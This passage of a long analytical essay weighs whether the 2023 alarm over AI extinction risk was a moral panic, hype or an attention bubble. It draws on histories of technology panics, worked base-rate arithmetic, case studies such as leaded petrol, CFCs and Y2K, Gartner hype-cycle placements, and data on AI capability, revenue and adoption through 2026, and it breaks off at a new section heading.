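Some complaints in these histories were sounder than the word "panic" suggests. Grady and Castro concede that the composer John Philip Sousa had a fair point in 1906 about machines that reproduced composers' work without payment, and they think worries about age ratings for films had merit. American musicians refused to make recordings in 1942 and gave way only in return for royalties. Grady and Castro say that society and markets often adapted to reduce the risks, but some of that adaptation consisted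 of rules and settlements that people won by complaining. They also call musicians' fears for their jobs unfounded because live music survived, but sound films put thousands of cinema musicians out of work within a few years.

### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made the broadest version of the historical claim in *Why AI Will Save the World*, writing that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to cars, radio and the internet, has set off a moral panic. He relied on the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper scares about new inventions. The essay appeared on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

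Andreessen divides the people calling for AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", an old distinction from the economics of regulation. During American Prohibition, Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they sincerely thought it was destroying society, while bootleggers profited from the ban. Andreessen's Baptists are the people who sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if licensing rules kept start-ups and open-source developers out of the market. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and gives the American banking reform of 2010 as an example, since the banks it was meant to restrain are now larger.

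This may describe lobbying well, but it does not show whether the Baptists are wrong. Andreessen accepts this, saying that a moral panic can inflate a legitimate concern and that bootleggers can use Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. He also suggests discounting the views of anyone paid to worry about AI. As with the technopanic paper, the same reasoning would be grounds for discounting his own essay, because AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*).

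His examples do not all support him either. Early critics of the car feared that it would kill people, and road accidents now kill more than a million people a year. In New York, overhead wires for electric lighting electrocuted several people in the 1880s, and the city cut many of the wires down. Both technologies were worth having, and both became safer partly because people were frightened of them. He argues separately against the risk of extinction, holding that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals because it is not alive, and will no more turn on us than a toaster will. If he is right about that, the warnings are mistaken, but whether he is right does not depend on how past panics turned out.

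### Orben's cycle and Harper's 1920s

Two scholars have described recurring alarms with more care, and neither concludes that the latest one must be false. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) studied worries about the effect of new media on children. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had examined were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and she compared some of them to alcoholics. Later writers said similar things about comics, television, video games and smartphones. Orben named the cycle after Sisyphus, who was condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever, because researchers start over with each new technology.

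Her cycle also has four stages, but they differ from Grady and Castro's. Society begins to worry about a technology. Politicians take up the worry, which wins them headlines, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory to build on, so they ask the same crude questions their predecessors asked about the last technology. Before they can produce useful answers, a newer technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that instead.

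According to Orben, these panics end because people move on, not because of evidence. The Pessimists Archive article *Too Much Too Much* cites her cycle but describes it as ending each time with the discovery that the old technology was harmless. If she is right, the fading of a fear is very weak evidence of whether it was justified. Her cycle also implies, contrary to Grady and Castro's prediction, that concern about AI should last until a newer technology displaces it, however familiar chatbots become.

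Orben also draws nearly the opposite lesson for policy. She expects truly harmful technologies to arrive eventually. She borrows David Collingridge's 1980 argument that by the time a technology's harm is obvious, society has built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. She therefore favours early decisions that governments keep under review and can correct. ITIF interviewed her in 2020 for a podcast, *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben*, but Grady and Castro's advice to wait is hard to reconcile with this part of her work.

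These fears may recur partly because people distrust technology they did not grow up with. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people were less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they had used it in their own youth. The evidence is mostly correlational, although reminding people of their own experience also changed their judgements. This explains parents' fear of smartphones well, but it explains Geoffrey Hinton's alarm about AI less well, because he had spent his career on neural networks. A column in TechCentral.ie, which otherwise treats fear of AI as one more overblown scare, concedes that the people who built AI now raise the loudest alarms and that this is new.

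Most past panics concerned morals, taste or jobs, but *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) compares today's fears of extinction with those of the 1920s. Winston Churchill wrote in 1924 that mankind had for the first time the tools to exterminate itself, and wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a township. H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expressed similar fears, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* robots wiped out the human race. Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, calls such episodes extinction panics, short periods of acute pessimism that pass as society adjusts to the changes that caused them. He thinks elites who fear for their position often create these panics.

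Harper says today's fears may have a basis. He regards the nuclear fears of the Cold War as a response to a real threat, and he wants governments to treat AI and other existential risks as urgent priorities. His history supports this. Churchill had only raised the tiny bomb as a question, but atomic bombs destroyed two Japanese cities 21 years after his essay. Nations also signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons in 1925, and armies did not use gas on Europe's battlefields in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation may explain that better than the treaty, however.

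The word "panic" fits 2023 poorly on Harper's own definition, which requires a conviction that humanity is beyond redemption and certain to destroy itself. Some campaigners came close to this, but the signatories of the pause letter and the extinction statement were asking for action, which makes sense only if the outcome is still open. The headline's claim that such panics arrive on schedule is also doubtful, since Harper mentions other bursts of extinction fear in the early nineteenth century, the Cold War and the 1960s and 1970s.

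### What a list of false alarms can tell us

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, wrote the main objection in the margin of his copy of Andreessen's essay. He asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology, and if so, where those people were in the Pessimists Archive.

A collection of only false alarms about past technologies does not show how likely the next alarm is to be false. Suppose there have been 100 alarms and an archivist keeps a file of the false ones. Whether 90 or 30 of the 100 were false, every entry in the file would be a false alarm. The file would be thicker in the first case, but its thickness would help a reader estimate the rate only if they also knew the total number of alarms and how thoroughly the archivist had searched.

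The estimate changes quickly once the list includes warnings that proved right. With 20 false alarms and nothing else, the false share is 100 percent. Add 5 sound warnings and it drops to 80 percent, add 20 and it is 50 percent, and with 60 it is 25 percent. A mixed list can still mislead if one kind of alarm is easier to find. Let *p* be the true share of alarms that are false, *f* the chance that a false alarm gets into the archive, and *s* the chance that a sound one does. The share of false alarms in the archive is then

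*fp* / (*fp* + *s*(1 − *p*)).

When *s* is zero, the result is 1 for any *p* above zero. If half of all alarms are false, and the archivist finds half of the false ones but a tenth of the sound ones, she will conclude that 83 percent are false. Something like this probably happens in practice, because people enjoy keeping an absurd headline about bicycles more than a correct memorandum about factory dust.

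In contrast to the Pessimists Archive, the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) mostly covers hazards that people had noticed long before governments acted. One of its 14 case studies is on asbestos, which has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency also looked for false positives, cases in which precautions later proved unnecessary, and found none strong enough to include. Someone who read only this volume might conclude that alarms are always right, which would be the same mistake as generalizing from the Pessimists Archive alone.

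The European Environment Agency tried to fill that gap in its second volume, in 2013. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four clear cases. Irish Environment lists these as the American swine flu campaign, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight, and adds that in about 30 of the 88 the evidence showed a real risk. The study shows how easily people call a warning false when it was not. But the figure of 4 in 88 measures how often an accusation of false alarm held up, not the share of all alarms that are false, and Hansen and Tickner were writing for an agency that favours precaution. No one has yet drawn a fair sample of all alarms, sound and unsound, so the base rate that the argument from past panics depends on is unknown.

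A list of past panics also cannot include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. In the CSIS essay that called AI the latest in a series of mistaken panics, James Lewis exempted nuclear weapons, the only technology he thinks has ever posed an existential risk. We survived that risk, but survival is weak evidence that a risk was small. If humanity had faced five independent dangers, each with a 10 percent chance of ending it, its chance of surviving all five would have been 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. If all five had been imaginary, it would have been certain to survive. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, so our survival favours the reassuring view only slightly.

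### Five alarms and how they ended

The count cannot settle the matter, so examining what distinguished good warnings from bad ones is more useful. Five cases with known outcomes are informative about this, although anyone can choose five cases to get any mix of true and false warnings.

The alarm over leaded petrol followed the tech panic cycle closely, and it was justified. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the new lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Newspapers wrote about "looney gas", and New York City banned the fuel. At a conference called by the US Surgeon General in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. They knew that lead was toxic but had little data on small doses in street air. An official committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers and in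 1926 found no good grounds for a ban. Restrictions lapsed, motorists embraced the fuel, and the fear subsided. An observer in 1930 would have placed leaded petrol at the "Moving On" stage of Grady and Castro's cycle. In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and the last country stopped in 2021.

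In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer. They calculated that the gases would rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Laboratory work supported the chemistry, and James Lovelock had already found CFCs accumulating in the air, but nobody had observed any loss of ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, although manufacturers disputed the theory. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica, worse than the models had predicted, and in 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which led to a near-complete phase-out. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. NASA scientists later simulated a world without controls and found that about two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared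 by 2065.

Whether Y2K was a false alarm remains disputed. Many programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. Programmers had pointed this out since the 1970s, and the consultant Peter de Jager drew wide attention to it in 1993 with an article titled "Doomsday 2000". Governments and companies spent an estimated 300 billion dollars or more on repairs. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, though a faulty computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Sceptics note that countries such as Italy and Russia, which prepared much less, also escaped serious trouble. Others reply that those countries depended less on old computers and benefited from corrected software made elsewhere. The fault was real, but the world may have overpaid to fix it. The European Environment Agency's first volume listed Y2K among the possible false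 alarms that deserved study.

Grey goo is the clearest failure of the five. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, imagined in 1986 that tiny self-copying machines might consume all life on Earth. The idea was widely covered in newspapers in 2003, when Prince Charles voiced worries about nanotechnology, although TechCentral.ie notes that he never used the phrase "grey goo". No such machine existed, and leading chemists doubted that one could. Drexler came to regret the term. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering investigated and concluded in 2004 that the scenario was too remote to concern regulators. They did recommend caution about ordinary nanoparticles, whose health effects nobody had properly tested, so the grey goo scare drew attention to a more modest and reasonable concern.

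Genetically modified food has a more mixed record. The English professor Paul Lewis coined "Frankenfood" in a letter to the New York Times in 1992, and environmental groups took up the cause. In 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that modified potatoes had harmed rats, but reviewers for the Royal Society found his experiment flawed. The European Union stopped approving new modified crops for about five years. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that eating such food is riskier than eating conventional food. They also found that herbicide-resistant weeds, which spread with some of the crops, had become a serious farming problem. The evidence has not supported the main fear, that the food is unsafe to eat, but some of the environmental worries were sound. According to The Nature Institute, the European Environment Agency still treated the crops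 in 2013 as a case with unresolved early warnings.

### What the sound alarms had in common

The expertise and motives of the people involved were poor guides to which alarms were justified. Drexler knew more about nanotechnology than almost anyone and was wrong about the danger. Consultants made a great deal of money from Y2K, but the bug was real, and in the ozone and lead disputes the people offering reassurance were the ones with products to sell. Dramatic language was also a poor guide, since "Doomsday 2000" described a real fault and "Frankenfood" a mostly imaginary illness.

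Whether other people could check the evidence was a much better guide to which alarms were sound. Anyone with a computer could set its clock to 2000 and watch a program fail. Chemists could test the reactions that Molina and Rowland described, and lead had already killed workers. Nobody could examine a self-copying nanomachine, and those who repeated Pusztai's claims had no agreed explanation of why genetically modified food in general should be poisonous. The sound alarms also gained support as research went on, while the grey goo theory lost the support of its own author.

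A feature of this kind can outweigh a poor record. Suppose that nine alarms in ten are false, as the writers on tech panics might say, and that outsiders have confirmed the mechanism behind 60 percent of sound alarms but only 10 percent of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a confirmed mechanism raises the odds that an alarm is sound from 1:9 to 6:9, or from 10 percent to 40 percent. Without one, the probability falls to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented too, but the example shows why the record of past alarms can only be a starting point.

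In May 2023 the evidence for the extinction warnings fell somewhere between that for grey goo and that for ozone depletion. Nobody had built a system that could escape human control and threaten humanity, and the extinction statement did not explain how one would. In that respect the warnings resembled Drexler's. But millions of people were already using the underlying technology, and it was improving quickly, whereas self-copying nanomachines were never built. Warnings about fraud, disinformation or lost work were easier to check, and the comparison with jazz and dime novels fits some of these better than it fits the extinction warnings.

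### The disaster that does not happen

Judging alarms by their outcomes is unfair to people whose warnings succeed, because a prevented disaster looks like one that was never coming. If countries had signed the ozone treaty a few years earlier, before the Antarctic hole appeared, Molina and Rowland's warning might now be in the Pessimists Archive as a false alarm.

Whether a quiet outcome counts against a warning depends on how people responded to the warning. If the alarm is false, a quiet outcome is almost certain. If the alarm is sound and precautions work nine times in ten, a quiet outcome has a probability of 0.9, so it is almost no evidence either way. If the alarm is sound and nobody acts, the probability might be 0.1, and a quiet outcome then favours the sceptics by about ten to one. The countries that prepared little for Y2K are therefore important evidence in the argument about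 it. Simulations like NASA's are also informative, as are repair logs, which record how many dangerous faults engineers found before they could do harm.

The requested six-month pause in AI development never happened, so years without disaster after 2023 would be better evidence against the AI warnings than an uneventful New Year was against the Y2K warnings. But companies added safeguards and governments began testing models, so one could still argue that the warnings worked. The people who feared extinction were also mostly worried about machines far more capable than GPT-4. The absence of disaster with weaker systems is little evidence against their warnings, and a fair test would have to consider how capable AI has become as well as how much time has passed.

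## The hype cycle, and fear as a form of promotion

The hype reading is easier to test than the argument from past panics, because testing it doesn't require waiting to see whether a disaster happens. On this reading, people were frightened in 2023 because they expected far too much of AI. If so, AI should have done less, spread more slowly and earned less in the following years than they expected. By late 2026 there is evidence on all three points.

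### Gartner's curve

The term "hype cycle" comes from Gartner, an American company that advises businesses on technology and has published hype-cycle charts since 1995. Each chart plots expectations as a line that climbs steeply, drops, and then rises gently to a plateau. Analysts place each technology at the point on the line they think it has reached.

Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), a summary of the Chinese edition of its AI report, describes five phases of the hype cycle. An Innovation Trigger, such as a breakthrough or a product launch, gets people talking. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, more people use the product, but there is still more hype than proof that it does what they need. In the Trough of Disillusionment, excitement fades and early customers complain of poor performance and low returns. On the Slope of Enlightenment, some customers begin to see benefits and others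 learn how to adapt the technology to their own work. Suppliers release second- and third-generation products at this stage, according to eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough* (2025), though conservative companies remain cautious. On the Plateau of Productivity, the technology becomes mainstream and clearly pays for itself. Gartner says that the full cycle often takes three to five years and that some technologies drop out along the way.

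The chart tracks what buyers hope to gain from a technology, not fear of it, so a place at the Peak in 2023 cannot by itself explain why people were talking about extinction.

### Generative AI on the chart

Gartner (2023) placed generative AI at the Peak that August, between the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and expected it to bring "transformational benefit" within two to five years. A year later Gartner (2024) described it as "over the Peak", and the chart that BigDATAwire (2024) reproduced showed it at the edge of the Trough. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that it was in the Trough by 2025. Gartner explained that companies had spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, but that fewer than 30 percent of managers in charge of AI said their chief executives were happy with the return.

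Gartner (2026) predicted in January that AI would stay in the Trough all year. CIO Dive quoted Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock as saying that expectations for AI "won't get lower than they are this year". Hwang wrote on the news site Digital Today that none of the 30 generative AI technologies Gartner assessed for 2026 had reached the Plateau. Gartner still placed generative AI in the Trough in September, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*.

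Generative AI has therefore travelled the first half of the curve almost on schedule. But Gartner's analysts decide where each technology goes, and they already believe in the curve, so the sequence is weak evidence for it. They also choose what to put on the chart. Gartner (2025) placed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, at the Peak while generative AI was sinking. In September 2026 its Japanese branch put "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models, at the Peak too, according to ITmedia's *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう“幻滅期* (2026). Two months earlier, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) had called large language models the most mature technology on the company's generative AI chart. These labels all cover much the same models, so by choosing among them an analyst can match almost any mood to some point on the curve.

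### Do technologies follow the curve?

Researchers who have tested the model have mostly found that it fits badly. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (2010), Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer argued that its curve adds together a short, bell-shaped burst of enthusiasm and the gradual, S-shaped improvement of a technology as it matures. This puts people's feelings and a machine's performance on the same axis, which makes it unclear what the height of a point means. Steinert and Leifer also followed technologies through successive annual charts and found that many did not move as the model implies.

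Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records in *The Hype Cycle Model* (2016). They found enough inconsistencies to suggest that researchers should keep studying peaks and disappointments but don't need Gartner's model to do so. The same year Michael Mullany, a technology investor, reviewed the emerging-technology charts published since 2000. The charts contained more than 200 technologies, over 50 of which appeared in only one year. He judged that only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, went from launch to plateau roughly as expected.

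The Economist made a similar count in August 2024, estimating that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies pass through excitement and despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Many others spread without a slump. The exact shares are uncertain because these counts depend on how a technology and a slump are defined, but they give little reason to treat the curve as a forecast. Gartner's placement in August 2023 correctly recorded that businesses were excited, but whether their expectations were inflated depends on what AI went on to do.

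### Promises, warnings and money

Sociologists who study technological expectations ask how a prediction changes the behaviour of the people who hear it. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente set out this approach in a 2006 article. Typically, a laboratory promises a new technology, investors fund it, rivals start similar work for fear of missing out, and governments draw up plans. The promise then becomes a target that engineers have to meet. Moore's law is a common example. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate, and the forecast came true partly because chipmakers believed it and planned their research around it.

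Warnings can attract money and allies in the same way. Donors give to organisations that promise to reduce the danger, young researchers choose to work on it, and politicians repeat the warnings. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recall that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. They think numbers make such warnings more powerful. Someone who claims that a measure would cut the risk by a certain percentage implies that others ought to adopt it, and the figure makes a forecast nobody can check seem precise.

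As with the campaigners' funding, none of this shows whether a particular promise or warning is sound. Investors funded research on mRNA vaccines for years before one reached the public, and they also put hundreds of millions of dollars into Theranos, whose blood-testing technology did not work.

### Criti-hype

The argument that fear was part of the hype is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. He meant critics who believe a company's boasts but present them as dangers. For instance, a firm claims that its software can control what people buy and think, and the critic calls this sinister, although neither has shown that the software works. Vinsel also used the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries", which describes problems it would be nice to have. Worrying about how to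 control a superintelligence assumes that somebody can build one.

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna applied this argument to AI in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They treat the "boosters", who promise abundance, and the "doomers", who predict extinction, as partners, because both believe that extremely powerful AI is coming. In their view, this belief distracts people from how unreliable the products are and from the companies that profit from them. Prospect repeated the point in 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The technology critic Paris Marx responded to Coxon by questioning whether people in the industry can be trusted to predict where the technology is heading.

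Some critics also see a commercial or political motive. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, written soon after the pause letter, suggests that Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried gained publicity and a reputation as visionaries by predicting an AI apocalypse, though it grants that both men may have believed it. According to El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Meredith Whittaker said in November 2025 that three or four companies were amassing unprecedented economic and computing power while "science-fiction scenarios" distracted the public. Caution had brought publicity before. In February 2019 OpenAI made headlines around the world by announcing that its language model GPT-2 was too risky to release in full. It released the whole model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

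Academic studies support parts of this case. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) collected 91 articles that mentioned ChatGPT, published in Canada's Globe and Mail and in The Economist up to 20 May 2023. Of the 55 that touched on education, 27 focused on the overwhelming scope of what AI could do, and 19 on vulnerability, fear or existential risk. The totals for all four themes add up to 70, so some articles must have combined more than one. Awe and fear did appear together, but Pedersen defines AI hype as a mixture of awe and dread, so a frightening article counts as hype even if the fear in it is reasonable.

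*Talking Existential Risk into Being* (2024), by Salla Westerstrand, Rauli Westerstrand and Jani Koskinen, tests the extinction argument against the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory that anyone who makes a serious assertion implicitly claims that it is true, that they are sincere, and that it is right by shared norms. The paper concludes that the argument falls short on all three, and warns that it could turn AI development into a strategic game that serves the economic interests of a few. But a text is much weaker evidence of its author's sincerity than of how well they argue, and sincerity matters most to a charge of promotion.

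Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 search results. Many assumed that machines would become conscious or self-aware, and definitions of artificial general intelligence were vague. Almost none discussed the chips, investment, politics or infrastructure that such a system would need. These are serious faults, and a reader who knew the subject only through these articles would have good reason for doubt.

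The review is much weaker on who promotes the fear and why. Bareis and colleagues write that powerful companies hype artificial general intelligence to raise their value, but they do not test this. Their sample left out blogs, news reports and company statements, where promotion would mostly appear, and only one of the 81 articles dealt with the strategic interests of technology companies. They also name Marc Andreessen among those who helped move the existential-risk agenda into American policymaking, although he wrote one of the best-known essays against it.

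### What the warners stood to gain

Many of the people who gave warnings had nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he spoke out, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were university professors, and Coxon gave up his job. Critics can answer that sincere people may still spread exaggerated claims about the technology, and Vinsel's argument does not depend on a commercial motive. But without that motive, the criticism is only that these people overestimated AI, and whether they did depends on what AI can do.

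Fear is also an awkward way to sell software. In 2024 Gartner forecast that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after a trial, partly because of inadequate risk controls (Campus Technology, *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects*, 2024). In October 2026 it gave the same reason for expecting companies to cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 (Gartner, 2026). These buyers are probably worried about leaked data and costly mistakes, and warnings that later versions of the product might kill everyone would not reassure them. Investors may react differently, since a technology powerful enough to threaten the world might also seem able to dominate a market.

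The warnings also invited regulation. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models and made developers liable for some disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Their opposition counts only a little against the idea that large companies spread fear to obtain rules, because Andreessen's bootleggers want rules that hold back their competitors, and this bill would have spared most of the small ones.

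The companies' opposition also fits a subtler version of that idea, in which executives enjoy the prestige of warning the world as long as no binding rules follow. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license powerful models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring official approval before release would be "disastrous". This change roughly matches the inverted-panic account's prediction that companies will soften their message once it threatens their business. But Altman is one executive, and he may have changed his mind about the danger, or about competition with China.

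### Capability since 2023

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has one of the few measures of capability that covers models from GPT-4 to those of 2026. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimate the length of task at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a figure of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers its tasks too short to give reliable estimates beyond 16 hours. A correction to its method in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, which is small compared with the sixtyfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

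These figures overstate what AI can do at work. A model that succeeds half the time needs somebody to check it, and the tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs. Tests can also be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, after finding that leading models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the problems it audited had tests that rejected correct answers. But none of these faults could produce an increase this large on its own, and the models kept improving after 2023.

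El Louadi, a management professor in Tunis, disputes the significance of this progress. His paper, dated 30 November 2025, challenges the classic argument that a machine able to improve itself could trigger an intelligence explosion and leave humans facing a superintelligence with the wrong goals. He argues that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea, that people designed every major advance from 2023 to 2025, and that gains are becoming more expensive. He concludes that a speculative financial bubble has amplified a speculative hypothesis.

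Much of his case depends on two graphs, and both have flaws. The first shows progress since 2012 as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. But as El Louadi explains, he calculated the line by putting the growth in computing power into a known scaling law, so it could not have shown an acceleration even if there had been one. The second compares research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with annual gains on a multiple-choice test called MMLU, which shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The maximum score on MMLU is 100 percent, and GPT-4 already scored about 86 percent in 2023, so the gains had to shrink as models approached full marks, however capable they were becoming.

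His observation about self-improvement was fair when he wrote it, but the situation is now less clear. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Critics of promotion are right to distrust this kind of claim, because it comes from a company with a product to sell and outsiders cannot easily check it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) independently tested AI agents on the questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

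### Customers, revenue and returns

Gartner (2023) forecast in October that more than 80 percent of enterprises would have used generative AI by 2026, up from under 5 percent. Surveys by the consultancy McKinsey suggest this was about right for the companies it surveys. A third of its respondents said in 2023 that their organisations regularly used generative AI, and 79 percent said so in 2025. The US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of all sizes, found far less use. In September 2023 fewer than 4 percent of firms used any AI to produce goods or services. The bureau later broadened its question, and with the new wording the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis noted in August 2026.

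Most of this use is shallow. In a Gartner survey, only 22 percent of organisations had successfully spread AI across several business units or put it first in their planning. Gartner reported in October 2026 that 17 percent had deployed AI agents, though more than 60 percent expected to within two years.

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than they expected. Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $200 million in revenue in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. By the end of 2024 its revenue was running at $6 billion a year, and by the end of 2025 at more than $20 billion, according to its chief financial officer, quoted by Sherwood News. The Business Times reported a rate above $40 billion in August 2026. Gartner (2026) forecast in July that customers' spending on general-purpose generative models would double in 2026, to $23.4 billion. Even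 if investors were too optimistic about AI in general, they underestimated how much people would pay for it.

The benefits to customers are harder to find. McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37 percent. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect strongly. They found no measurable change in earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Newer tools are much better, but Demirer,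 Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

American factories took about three decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and workflows that had suited steam. Weak effects in a technology's first few years could therefore mean that it is overrated, or that it is useful but companies have not yet learned to use it.

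Investors have bet heavily on the second possibility. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in total in 2026, up 77 percent on the year before, according to a tally that Tom's Hardware reported. Gartner (2026) calculated that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending, financing costs and a 12 percent return. If the pace of spending continues, it thinks more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure could be at risk of impairment, meaning that owners would have to record it as worth less than they had paid. El Louadi borrows the economist David McWilliams's phrase "digital lettuce" for AI chips because they lose value so quickly.

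The total spending figures do little to ease this worry. In January, Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI would rise by 44 percent in 2026, to about $2.5 trillion, while the technology was in the Trough. By September it had raised the growth forecast to 49.5 percent. Infrastructure accounted for 54 percent of the January total, and AI models for about 1 percent. This growth does not refute the hype cycle, because much of it came from technology companies building capacity for customers they hope to have, which they would also do in a bubble.

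### Profits, capability and danger

The word "hype" can mean overestimating how much money AI will make, what it can do, or how dangerous it is, and the evidence since 2023 is different for each. Early forecasts of how much money AI would make were too low for the companies that sell it, but many customers have gained little, and investors may yet lose a great deal. Salespeople exaggerated AI's abilities and still do, but people who expected in 2023 that the systems would soon do much more have been right so far. Neither share prices nor test scores can settle whether people have overestimated the danger.

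Investors can be badly wrong about profits even when engineers are right about a technology. In the 1840s many British investors lost heavily on railway shares, but the railways carried passengers for generations. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, technology shares collapsed while the number of people using the internet kept growing. If the AI boom ended in the same way, sceptics would probably say that the fear of extinction had been hype too. That would be a poor inference, because a system that can break into a power station is no safer if its maker goes bankrupt. A crash might reduce the danger by leaving companies with less money to train larger models, but that would not show that the earlier fear was mistaken.

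The growth in capability weakens the criti-hype argument more, because that argument relies on the claim that critics of AI had accepted a false picture of its power. There was a good case for that claim in 2023, but by 2026 it is harder to describe the products as weak systems that seem impressive only because of marketing. More capable systems may still be easy to control, just as airliners became safer as they became faster and larger. But anyone who thinks the danger was hype now has to argue about control and about the record of harm, which a later section covers.

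The timing of the fear is another difficulty for the hype reading, which implies that alarm should fade along with the sales talk. In September 2026, when Gartner's corporate customers were about as disillusioned as Gartner thought they would get, Coxon's resignation set off what Prospect called a "frenzied" debate about extinction. A defender of the hype reading can reply that a new peak had arrived, since Gartner's Japanese chart had frontier AI at the Peak that same month. But this reply lets each new model start its own cycle. If every advance in AI counts as fresh hype, a revival of fear after an advance could never count against the hype reading, even if people were responding to a real advance.

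## Attention bubbles: how alarm can feed on itself and run out

Unlike the hype explanation, the attention-bubble explanation does not depend on whether people overestimated AI. Research on how beliefs spread could explain why attention rose, and research on how public issues fade could explain why it collapsed.

### Following the people ahead

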